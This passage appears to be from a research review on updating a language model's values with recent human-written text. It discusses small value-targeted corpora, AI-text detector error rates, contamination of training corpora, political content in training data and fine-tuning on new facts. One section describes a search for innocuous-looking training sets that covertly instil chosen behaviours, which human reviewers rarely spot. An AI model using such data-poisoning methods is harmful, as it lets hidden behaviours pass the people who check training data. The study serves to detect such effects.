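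The results are perplexities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and a lower value means the model predicts the text better.

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on other Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on animal-welfare passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each copy improved on the kind of text it trained on and changed little on the other kind. The paper's summary describes the animal-welfare test text as held out from training, but its methods section describes testing the copies on the same two sets they trained on. Some of the improvement may therefore be memorization.

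Brazilek and colleagues also estimated how much each passage helped the model predict the answers to 80 questions about animal welfare, such as a supermarket's policy. In all five training runs, the ten most helpful passages came from the volunteers. For questions about other aspects of the same companies, only four to six of the top ten did, as expected by chance. The most helpful passages gave specific commitments with dates, while brief statements of a politician's position helped little.

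None of this shows that the model became more favorable to animals. Predicting a sentence about cage-free eggs requires vocabulary and facts, and a model can acquire both without changing its judgements. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, had the same problem when they compared passages that differed only in style. Passages with moral vocabulary appeared to have a strong effect on perplexity, but the effect almost disappeared once both sets contained the same animal-welfare words.

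### Text written to instil a value

Purpose-written text has produced larger shifts from much less material. In an early demonstration at OpenAI, described in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) wrote position statements on eight sensitive subjects, including the statement that human beauty is subjective. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with these statements. Ten of the questions targeted subjects on which the model had done badly, and the other 70 covered general topics such as history and technology. The answers were 40 to 340 words long, so the whole set was at most about 36,000 tokens.

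"Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets" (2021) describes fine-tuning GPT-3 models of eight sizes on 80 answers written to reflect a set of position statements, and fine-tuning control copies on 100 neutral passages from books and Wikipedia. Three people rated each model's answers for agreement with the position statements, without knowing which model had written them. The models trained on the 80 answers scored higher at every size, and the improvement grew with model size. On a measure of toxic language, the control copies fell between the original models and those trained on the 80 answers, which suggests that good prose alone helped a little. Most scores on general abilities stayed within one percentage point of the original.

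Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close match in the training set, so the models had not simply memorized answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the training brought out attitudes already present in GPT-3's original training text. If so, the result is evidence that a small corpus can reweight attitudes a model has already learned, but only weak evidence that it can teach new ones. The training used questions and answers, which makes it closer to supervised fine-tuning than to continual pretraining on plain text.

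Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animal compassion are closer in form, since the model learned from them by ordinary next-token prediction. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote them from a template that varied the institution, subject and type of document but repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations". They were invented memos, abstracts and news stories reporting that compassionate policies produced better results, and they never told the reader to care about animals.

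The documents' early lead over question-and-answer pairs with similar content shrank quickly during unrelated instruction tuning:

| Unrelated instruction samples | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The right-hand model gained 11 points from training that had nothing to do with animals, so the test partly measures how well a model answers questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found the same effect elsewhere, when generic instruction tuning raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. The model trained on documents also learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the other (5.12 million versus 0.19 million), so the 36-point difference can't be attributed to format alone.

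Another of their experiments has a better control. They trained one model on animal-welfare documents and another on documents about urban density made in the same way, and the models scored 55.7% and 44.8% respectively. That 11-point gap is probably a fairer estimate of the content's effect than the 36-point gap, although the two experiments are not directly comparable.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh make conflicting claims about whether the change lasts. They write in their list of contributions that the gains survive later fine-tuning, but in their summary that the advantage disappears after 5,000 samples. Both claims have some support. The 6-point difference after 2,500 samples was statistically significant, and compassion towards humans, which the documents never mentioned, stayed higher than in the urban-density control after instruction tuning. Different parts of the work also give the number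 of documents as 2,500 generated (2,200 of them for training), 2,700, 3,000 and 5,400, and one passage gives the corpus size as 3 million tokens instead of 5.12 million. The dose is therefore uncertain by nearly a factor of two for anyone planning from these results.

The model that wrote the training documents had a large effect on the score. Documents written by Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast and 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 using the same template. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained only one model on each set, so some of the difference may be chance. If the difference is real, wording that looks incidental can matter almost as much as content, and results from machine-written documents may not predict the effect of human-written ones.

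### Assertion and hedging

Brazilek and Dunn tested the effect of wording directly. They used 1,000 pairs of passages about animals, each passage about 140 characters long. The two passages in a pair differed in one of ten features of style. For example, one passage reported that sensors had "conclusively confirmed" a trapped animal, and its partner reported that preliminary data suggested there might be one. For each feature, they trained one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it. Each set was only about 3,000 tokens.

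To measure the result they wrote 50 questions with two answers each. One answer favored animal welfare. The other acknowledged the concern but came to a different conclusion, in nearly the same vocabulary. The preference score is

preference = average log P(token) in the favorable answer − average log P(token) in the other answer

averaged over the 50 questions. The original Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.774, which means that tokens in the favorable answers were typically about 2.2 times as probable (e^0.774) as tokens in the others. It already preferred the favorable answer to 48 of the 50 questions, and so did the original Mistral 7B, with a preference score of 0.594.

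| Feature | Llama 1B, feature present | Llama 1B, feature absent | Llama 1B difference | Mistral 7B difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.688 | 0.496 | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | 0.891 | 0.717 | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | 0.656 | 0.485 | +0.171 | +0.043 |
| Hedging | 0.663 | 0.805 | −0.142 | −0.095 |
| Concrete sensory detail | 0.679 | 0.742 | −0.064 | −0.072 |

Assertive and moralizing text produced a stronger preference than hedged text and plain description. In the 1B model, evaluative words, storytelling, severe harm and an immediate time frame also produced a stronger preference than their counterparts, while first-person narration made no difference. But most of the Llama scores are below the original 0.774. Passages expressing certainty lowered the preference by 0.086 and their tentative counterparts lowered it by 0.278, so much of the apparent benefit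 of assertive writing is that it lowered the preference less. Moral vocabulary was one of the few features that raised the preference above its starting point.

The Mistral results raise doubts about individual features. Certainty and hedging are almost the same contrast, yet certainty had a negligible effect on Mistral and hedging had a clear one. Brazilek and Dunn repeated every run five times with the same passages in a different order, so the statistical tests don't show whether 100 other passages would give the same ranking. Their advice to assert a position also goes a little beyond the evidence, because a passage asserting that an animal is in a ventilation shaft takes no moral position.

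The larger model moved less on several features, though not on all. Severe harm, for example, had an effect of 0.110 on Mistral and 0.103 on Llama. Brazilek and Dunn think that 100 passages are barely enough to shift a 7B model. The larger model's smaller shifts seem to contradict Solaiman and Dennison, who found larger effects in larger models. However, their GPT-3 models came from one family and learned from full answers to questions, whereas Llama and Mistral differ in developer and original training text as well as size. These two results are not enough to predict whether a refresh would work better on a larger model.

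The finding on hedging is more useful for a refresh. News reports and academic articles describe and qualify, while columns and personal essays take sides, so two recent corpora of the same size and date could move a model by different amounts. This is another reason to use the same mix of article types in the fresh corpus and the old-text control.

### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

Training on a corpus can also shift a model's views on subjects the corpus never mentions. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* as one of a few dozen known cases of training data with unexpected side effects, and they set out to find more automatically.

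Researchers searched for sets of about 150 questions and answers that looked like ordinary training data but gave a model one of eight chosen behaviors, including a nineteenth-century persona. They tested each set by training Qwen3 1.7B on it, asking the model questions such as what year it was, and having another model judge the answers. The search produced 6,575 working sets. When the researchers trained five other models on these sets, 85% of the nineteenth-century sets significantly increased the behavior in all five models, compared with 72% of the sets for all eight behaviors combined.

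These results don't show how often ordinary text has such effects, because the search kept only the sets that worked. The increases were also often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same set again. Still, the results suggest that models learn a period's vocabulary, beliefs and manners together from their original training text, so a few clues to the date can bring them out.

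This could help with a value refresh. Documents in a fresh corpus disagree about most things but all come from the same few years, and that shared period might move a model's answers even on questions the corpus barely covers. However, a model trained on a great many nineteenth-century books can adopt a nineteenth-century manner, while a model with a 2023 cutoff has no comparable picture of 2026. Clues to the present might therefore only bring out the latest period it has learned about. That would still correct a model whose answers blend several decades, as Saha and colleagues' results suggest many do, but it would not supply attitudes that formed after the cutoff.

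The same mechanism could distort the old-text control. If newspapers from 2021 push a model towards the views of 2021, the control shifts backwards while the refreshed model shifts forwards, so the difference between them overstates the effect of the recent text. Comparing both with the original model would reveal this.

Reading the corpus beforehand is unlikely to reveal such side effects. Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to pick, from the eight behaviors, one that a given set would produce. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best language model they tested reached 86%, so developers might catch more by also having a model screen the corpus.

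### Why ordinary recent text pushes less

Unlike ordinary recent text, a purpose-written corpus covers only one side of one value. The loss formula can be used to estimate how much difference this makes.

Suppose that sentences about weekend flights end in either "acceptable" or "selfish", and that the model gives "acceptable" a probability of q. Each sentence that ends in "acceptable" raises the score of that word in proportion to 1 − q. Each sentence that ends in "selfish" lowers it in proportion to q. If a corpus has n such sentences and a share s of them end in "acceptable", the total push at the start of training is

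n × [s(1 − q) − (1 − s)q] = n × (s − q)

In the earlier example, the original model agreed 61% of the time and the current public agrees 52% of the time. A corpus that reflects the public pushes the model by 0.52 − 0.61 = −0.09 per sentence. A corpus written entirely against flying pushes it by −0.61 per sentence, nearly seven times as much. The balanced corpus stops pushing when the model reaches 52%, which is what a refresh should do, while the one-sided corpus keeps pushing towards zero.

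The amount of relevant text matters even more. Take a corpus of 5 million tokens, made up of 5,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and suppose that one document in 200 takes a position on flying:

| Corpus | Documents about flying | Push per document | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recent text | 25 | −0.09 | −2.25 |
| Written against flying | 5,000 | −0.61 | −3,050 |

At the start, the one-sided corpus pushes more than 1,300 times as hard as ordinary text. The real ratio would be smaller, because the push from repeated documents shrinks as the model learns, and documents on related subjects in the ordinary text, such as climate change, would also have some effect. Even so, success with 5 million purpose-written tokens is no reason to expect success with 5 million tokens of ordinary text.

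A sample of 25 documents can also push the model away from the public's view by chance. If each document has a 52% chance of presenting flying as acceptable, there is about a one in six chance that 16 or more will. That is at least 64% of the sample, above the model's 61%. Training for longer on the same documents would not correct the error.

Purpose-written documents can also describe the assistant itself. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents promoting animal welfare with documents reporting that helpful AI assistants naturally develop compassion, and the second kind made the model noticeably more compassionate. A newspaper column gives its author's opinion, not a claim about what a chatbot should advise, so a model can learn to predict that columnists now disapprove of weekend flights and still give the same advice about them as before.

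Developers could make ordinary text shift a model's views more by selecting documents on the subjects they want to update, as Chu and colleagues did with the coronavirus, and by preferring opinion pieces, which are more assertive than reports. But people who publish opinions are a small and unusual part of the public, and under the formula, the model moves towards the mix of views among those writers, whatever the rest of the country thinks.

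## Assembling recent text that is known to be written by people

Opinion columns may change a model's values more than news reports do, but developers need good reason to believe that people wrote them. A date before 2022 was enough to establish this for older text, but for recent text developers have to find out how each document was written or infer it from the wording.

### How much new text is machine-written

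The highest recent estimate of how much online text is machine-written comes from the marketing agency Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and counted an article as machine-written if a detector attributed most of it to AI. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new websites through the Internet Archive. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that about 35% of them were fully or partly machine-written by mid-2025. Part of the difference is that Graphite counted only articles, which marketers have a commercial reason to produce in bulk.

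Graphite's flat 50% is consistent with the rising share that Visokay and colleagues found, because they measured both old and new pages. If half of new pages are machine-written, the overall share will keep rising towards half as new pages accumulate.

The share of machine text also depends on the type of site. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 machine text appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Pew Research Center put the figure for .edu and .gov pages at around 1%. Choosing where to collect text can therefore remove more machine writing than a mediocre detector would.

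Even finding recent pages is difficult. Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10–15% of the pages it sampled, and those pages were not a random subset. A developer collecting from the open web will have to discard most pages before checking who wrote them.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest. The volumes and costs are rough estimates.

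| Evidence that a person wrote the text | Likely volume | Main cost | Right to train on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone observed or recorded the writing | A few million tokens | Writers' time | The contract can grant it |
| Transcript of speech | Around 12 million tokens a year from one busy parliament | Transcription and checking | Often free for official records; broadcasters' permission for the rest |
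| Publication with editors and a no-AI policy | Hundreds of millions of tokens a year before applying the policy test | Licence fees | Publishers usually hold it |
| Signed record of origin | Probably very little plain text so far | Software, and persuading publishers to use it | The signature doesn't change it |
| Detector score | Billions of tokens | Computing, or a fee per word | Depends on each site |

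Observation of people as they write is the only kind of evidence that covers the writing process. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on AITDNA, a small collection of observed writing. It contains 353 English essays and scientific texts by recruited authors, with a record of how much of each text a model produced. Authors wrote 95 of the texts without AI. In the other 258, models typically produced 77% of the tokens. Developers who pay writers but don't watch them may get a lot of text written mostly by models.

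Suppose a writer earns $20 an hour and produces 500 words, or about 670 tokens, in that time. The text costs about $30 per thousand tokens, so 5 million tokens would cost $150,000 and a billion would cost $30 million. Conversation is much cheaper. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 12,000 tokens an hour, so at the same wage the speaker's time for 5 million tokens costs about $8,300, plus the cost of interviewers and transcription. In both cases the developers choose the questions, and people who are asked about flying may express opinions they would not have thought to write down.

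Transcribed speech may not be human-written if the speaker reads from a script. A parliamentary record shows that a member gave a speech, but a chatbot or an assistant may have drafted it. Questions, interruptions and radio phone-ins are safer because the speakers have little time to consult anything. Transcription can also change the wording, since official reporters tidy up what members say and automatic systems can replace an unclear word with a guess. Rights are less of a problem for official records. The UK Parliament, for example, releases its debates under an open licence.

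Edited publications supply far more text. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers over three months in 2025. At an average of 787 tokens each, that is about 147 million tokens, or nearly 590 million a year at that rate. Pangram, a commercial detector, labeled 5.2% of the articles machine-written and another 4.0% mixed.

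Very few newspapers promise that people write their articles. Russell and colleagues looked up the outlets behind 200 flagged articles and found that 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and two banned it. Bans may be more common elsewhere, since an outlet with a ban is less likely to appear in a sample of flagged articles, but few developers could fill a corpus with such outlets alone. Freelancers and guest writers may also not follow an outlet's policy. Licensing is another obstacle, as some newspaper groups are suing AI companies for training on their articles. Russell and colleagues released links to the articles without the text.

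To create a signed record of origin, the publisher's software computes a short code from the exact text and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. A trusted time stamp also shows when it was signed. The record doesn't prove who wrote the text, because a person can paste a chatbot's answer into the editor before signing. Logging the typing too would make the evidence much stronger, although a determined cheat could still retype a chatbot's answer from another screen.

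Detector scores are the easiest evidence to obtain for large collections. Visokay and colleagues ran the open version of Pangram at about 30 texts a second, so a million documents would take a little over nine hours. Commercial tools cost more. Pangram 4 charges by the word, so the team used it on only 20,100 old web pages and some test collections, cutting each page off at 750 words. Detectors infer authorship from a text's wording, so the reliability of their scores depends on their error rates.

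### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can reject text that a person wrote (a false positive) or pass text that a model wrote (a miss). Researchers measure false positives on writing from before ChatGPT and misses on text they generated with models.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (BFI, 2025), a University of Chicago research brief on work by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports that Pangram had near-zero error rates and that open-source alternatives misclassified up to 78% of human text. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested three commercial detectors on 495 pre-ChatGPT passages by 99 authors. The results, reported in The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, appear below with those of other tests.

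| Test | Detector | Human text rejected | Machine text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 495 | At most 0.7% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 3.8% | At most 0.7% |
| Graphite | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | 1.4–1.8% | 0.1–2.0% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | About 13% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Open Pangram, English-only pages | 4.5% | 28% |

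The 13% is calculated from two figures that Visokay and colleagues report. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the open version missed and 4% of the texts that the open version caught.

The low miss rates come from easy tests. Graphite and Epoch AI generated articles from simple prompts with current models. Visokay and colleagues used RAID, which covers many subjects and models, mostly from around 2023. Pangram 4 may do better on newer models, but a fresh corpus could contain machine text from any year since 2022. When Epoch AI asked models to imitate a particular author, detection rates dropped sharply. Graphite didn't test articles that a model drafted and a person rewrote, which is probably how many careful writers use AI.

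The false positive rates also depend on the source of the human text. Visokay and colleagues set the open detector to reject 1% of human writing in a test collection. On web pages from before 2022, it rejected 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Graphite's 1.8% false positive rate for Pangram may be too high because Graphite tested old articles as they appeared in a 2026 crawl, and publishers may have rewritten some of them with AI by then. Visokay and colleagues avoided this problem by using copies that Common Crawl had archived before 2022.

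Tests on pre-2022 text can't measure how detectors treat people who have picked up a chatbot's phrasing, because the writers had no chatbots to imitate. Pew Research Center found that em dashes are about twice as frequent on the web as in 2023, and that words such as "delve" have more than doubled in use. Its counts include machine-written pages, so they don't separate out how much of the increase is due to people. But if human writing is moving towards machine style, detectors will reject more of it than their published false-positive rates imply.

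### Errors against non-native writers

People writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which some detectors treat as signs of machine-written text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) summarizes a 2023 experiment in which one of seven detectors flagged nearly 98% of English test essays by Chinese students.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available AI-text detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, using 135,389 pairs of original and edited versions from a professional editing service. The share of manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 wrongly flagged was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25.2% for Fast-DetectGPT, 93.1% for RoBERTa and 100% for a method based on word ranks.

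The pairs also show that style alone changes a detector's result. After a human editor improved the English, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 31.6% of the manuscripts, up from 25.2%, while another detector, MAGE, flagged 7.6%, down from 16.7%. One of the three researchers works for the editing company, which permits AI tools only for grammar checks. This affiliation matters little for the 2018–2022 originals, which the company had not yet edited.

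Park and colleagues ran every detector at its standard settings, so calibration might fix some of the worst results. They also left out the leading commercial tools. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites the detection company Turnitin's own claim that its false positives differ significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. The paper also notes anecdotal reports of similar errors against autistic writers.

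When a detector wrongly rejects human text, it changes the mix of opinions in the refresh corpus. Suppose non-native speakers wrote 10% of the human documents, and the detector rejects 25% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's. Their share of the remaining human documents falls to 7.8%.

### The contamination sum

The share of machine text left after filtering is

c = m × u / [m × u + (1 − m) × (1 − f)]

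where m is the machine-written share of the candidate pages, u is the fraction of machine pages the detector misses and f is the fraction of human pages it rejects.

Suppose half of the candidate pages are machine-written, and the detector rejects 98% of those and 1% of the human-written pages. Of every 1,000 candidates, 10 machine-written and 495 human-written pages remain. About 2% of the remaining pages (10/505) are machine-written, which is about 20 million tokens in a billion-token corpus if the pages are of similar length.

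| Candidates and detector | Machine share before | Missed | Human text rejected | Machine share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles, very good detector | 50% | 2% | 1% | 2.0% |
| New articles, Pangram 4 on RAID | 50% | 13% | 0.01% | 11.5% |
| New articles, open Pangram, English | 50% | 28% | 4.5% | 22.7% |
| New articles, open Pangram, other languages | 50% | 64% | 1% | 39.2% |
| US newspapers, very good detector | 9.1% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

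Starting with newspapers reduces contamination tenfold with the same detector. The false positive rate has little effect on contamination. Raising it from 1% to 25% in the first row would increase the machine share only to 2.6%, though the developers would lose a quarter of the human text.

Keeping only pages that pass two detectors removes less machine text than it would if the detectors' misses were independent. On RAID, Binoculars and the open version of Pangram each missed about 28% of machine texts. If their misses were independent, about 8% would get past both. Visokay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between them, which raises the figure to about 13%.

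How much contamination a refresh can tolerate depends on the opinions in the machine text. In the weekend-flights example, suppose human writers match the public's 52% approval and machine text matches the original model's 61%. With 2% contamination, approval in the corpus would be 52.2%, which hardly matters. With 22.7%, it would be 54%, so even a perfectly effective refresh would close only about three-quarters of the gap. Contamination may also change the tone. According to The Decoder, Dolezal and colleagues found that the growth of machine text was associated with a narrower range of meaning and a more positive tone.

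The formula counts every page as written by either a person or a machine, but many articles are a mixture. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that people use AI to outline, draft, rewrite and edit. A columnist who has a chatbot correct her grammar still gives her own opinion, but one who asks it for an argument and approves the result may be passing on the model's opinion. No detector can tell these two cases apart. Rejecting every document labeled "mixed" would also discard some human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed labels and accepted lower confidence.

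A detector's result on a single document is also weak evidence. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the question was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

Developers can measure most of these error rates on their own sources. Running the detector on each publication's articles from before 2022 gives the false positive rate for that publication. Running it on articles that several models generated on the same subjects, including some that people then rewrote, gives a miss rate. Observed writing is too expensive to fill the corpus, but a few hundred current samples would show whether the detector now rejects writing by people who have picked up AI phrasing.

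### Whose writing passes the checks

People who write for a living produce most of the text that developers can verify. Parliamentary records contain the words of politicians, and newspapers contain those of journalists and invited contributors. Most people express opinions in conversation, private messages and short posts, which rarely qualify as verified text. Common Crawl misses much of social media because it can't get past logins and blocks on crawlers. Visokay and colleagues excluded texts under 500 characters because AI detectors are unreliable on them. Even the commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

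Opinion pages show the problem most clearly. Russell and colleagues collected 44,803 opinion articles that the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* published between August 2022 and September 2025. The articles contain about 48 million tokens, or nearly 16 million a year, so four months of them would fill a 5-million-token corpus. Many of the people who wrote the flagged pieces were senators, governors, chief executives and Nobel prize winners. Training on such a corpus would move a model towards the views of prominent Americans.

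At the three papers, Pangram flagged 4.5% of recent opinion articles as containing machine text, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Opinion articles are the most useful for a refresh, but they also need the most checking.

Removing flagged articles skews the corpus further. Among newspapers that Russell and colleagues could match to circulation figures, 1.7% of articles were flagged at papers selling more than 100,000 copies and 9.3% at smaller ones. The flagged share was 8.0% for articles in English and 31.0% for those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Filtering would therefore remove a larger share of the coverage serving local and Spanish-speaking communities than of national coverage.

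### How little text takes a political position

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured how much training text is political. They sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of four collections used in pretraining or midtraining, excluding code and mathematics subsets. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them broke ties.

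On average, only 5.4% of the documents leaned left or right. In the main pretraining collection for Olmo 3, 3.8% leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. The neutral category includes both balanced documents and those with no political content, and a separate topic analysis found that most were not about politics.

If a fresh corpus had the same proportions, 5,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each would include about 270 with a political leaning, or about 34 for each of the eight policy areas that Ceron and colleagues studied if they were spread evenly. The earlier assumption that one document in 200 takes a position on flying, which would be 25 documents here, was therefore generous.

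The 5.4% figure could be too low, because on a test set of news articles the classifier found only 59% of the left-leaning documents and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Many documents also express values that aren't political in this sense, such as views on how to treat a difficult parent. A newspaper corpus would presumably contain more politics than web pages do.

Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the documents with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. Across the eight policy areas, the two had an average correlation of 0.88. They caution that this doesn't prove the data caused the answers. The four collections also correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match a collection it had never trained on almost as well. Unless recent text has moved far from that common pattern, an unselected fresh corpus would teach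 a model little new about politics.

### Taking, balancing or selecting

The simplest approach is to use verified recent text without judging the opinions in it, but the corpus then inherits the skew of its sources. If 40% of verified writers approve of weekend flights and 52% of the public do, training will pull the model past the public's position towards the writers'. The gap may grow later, because further training can amplify the majority opinion.

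A second approach is to balance the corpus using surveys. One version weights documents by the writer's demographic group, as pollsters do when their sample has too few people from some group. If people under 30 are 20% of adults but wrote 5% of the documents, each of their documents counts four times. This corrects the mix of writers without anyone having to judge their opinions, but it fails when documents are scarce. With 25 documents about flying, only one or two would come from people under 30, and those would represent a fifth of adults. Writers who publish may also differ from others of their age.

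The other version weights documents by the opinions they express. Documents that approve of flying would count 1.3 times (0.52/0.40) and documents that disapprove 0.8 times (0.48/0.60), which brings the corpus to 52% approval. This requires a classifier that detects each side equally well. At the detection rates that Ceron and colleagues found on news, 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning articles would be counted as 59 and 75, and a developer who balanced those counts would give left-leaning articles about 27% too much weight. The developers would also have to set aside some of the survey questions to test the result.

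Weighting by opinion also weakens the reason for buying recent text. If the survey supplies the target, columns from 2021 weighted to match a 2026 poll could work about as well, and nobody would need to verify that people wrote them. Newer text would still be necessary for subjects that nobody wrote about in 2021.

Developers can also select documents that take a particular position. This produces the largest shift per token, especially when the writing is assertive. However, a one-sided corpus keeps pushing the model in the same direction even after it reaches the public's position. The shift would come from the position the developers chose, so a control corpus of old text selected the same way would move the model about as far, and the measured effect of recency would be close to zero.

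Selecting documents by subject is different from selecting them by viewpoint, provided the developers keep documents on every side. The two can still overlap, because filters for hateful text, like the one Feng and colleagues used, also remove opinions that some people hold. Ceron and colleagues consider true neutrality impossible, so they ask developers to document what their data contains rather than include equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. For a fresh corpus, that means publishing the selection rules, the sources and the share of documents on each side before and after filtering. Developers who want to change a value can state it openly, as Solaiman and Dennison did with their written position statements.

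## Teaching a model about events and norms it has never read about

A well-chosen corpus can still fail to teach a model anything new. If a recent column calls weekend flights selfish, a model with a 2021 cutoff can already express that opinion in many wordings, so training on the column tends to make the opinion more likely in other wordings too. But if a column says that students should declare a chatbot's help with an essay, the model has seen almost no related text and may learn only to continue that particular sentence.

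### Bringing out recent knowledge a model already has

Some of a model's lag disappears without any new content. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. LLaMA 2 70B, an open model, had training data up to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

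The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 of the questions, paired with the answers that were correct in 2022. They then tested it on 9,000 questions from other Wikipedia pages. None of the questions mentioned a year. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

| LLaMA 2 70B | Score against 2022 answers | Score against the best-matching year, 2000–2023 |
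|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt names 2022 and gives five examples | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the score for 2022 by 62%, while the model gave about as many answers that were correct for some year as before. Prompting without fine-tuning did nearly as well, which also suggests that the model already contained the recent answers. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not shift the model towards the present.

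The method works less well for the last months before the cutoff. LLaMA 2 was easier to align with 2019 than with 2022, probably because people keep writing about a year's events long after the year ends, so the training text contained less about 2022.

This result is about facts, and attitudes may behave differently. Naming the latest survey year hardly changed the answers of the models that Daryani and colleagues tested, whereas naming 2022 helped LLaMA 2 considerably with facts. Writers date opinions much less often than facts, so a model may have little basis for sorting opinions by year. Developers can check this with a small fine-tuning run on dated facts from before the cutoff, to see whether the model's expressed values change too. If they do, developers could do part of the refresh without a fresh corpus.

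### What happens when the facts are new

The standard warning about training on new facts comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). To find out which facts PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, already knew, they asked it each short-answer factual question 170 times, using ten sets of example questions and collecting both the most likely answer and random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. For example, the model never placed Benedict in Hubbard County, and guessed states such as Louisiana and Texas.

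They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions. The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions peaked when a copy had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, then fell as it learned the rest. A simple equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

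accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the copy has learned, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, learning all of it should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. Accuracy actually fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The damage was worst when every fact in the set was unknown. On test questions that the original model reliably got right, accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

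Gekhman and colleagues propose stopping early or removing the unknown facts, but either would discard the new content that a refresh is supposed to add. They also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know", which prevented the fall in accuracy but led the model to decline more than 40% of the test questions.

A fresh corpus contains both old disputes and new events. If plain text behaves like these question-and-answer sets, a short training run will shift the model's answers on the old disputes before it teaches the new events. A run long enough to teach the events could make the model lose older knowledge.

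### Why new facts disturb old ones

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, which are newer. Training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts cut accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. Training on known facts alone did not cause this drop.

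They then looked for the cause by inventing places and teaching a model which country each was in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random strings of letters and digits. After 10,000 invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 points with the random strings. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and at most 4 with the random strings.

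Their explanation is that learning a new fact also shifts the model's answers to old questions, in proportion to how similarly the model represents the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. A random string resembles no subject the model knows, so learning a fact about it changes the model's other answers very little.

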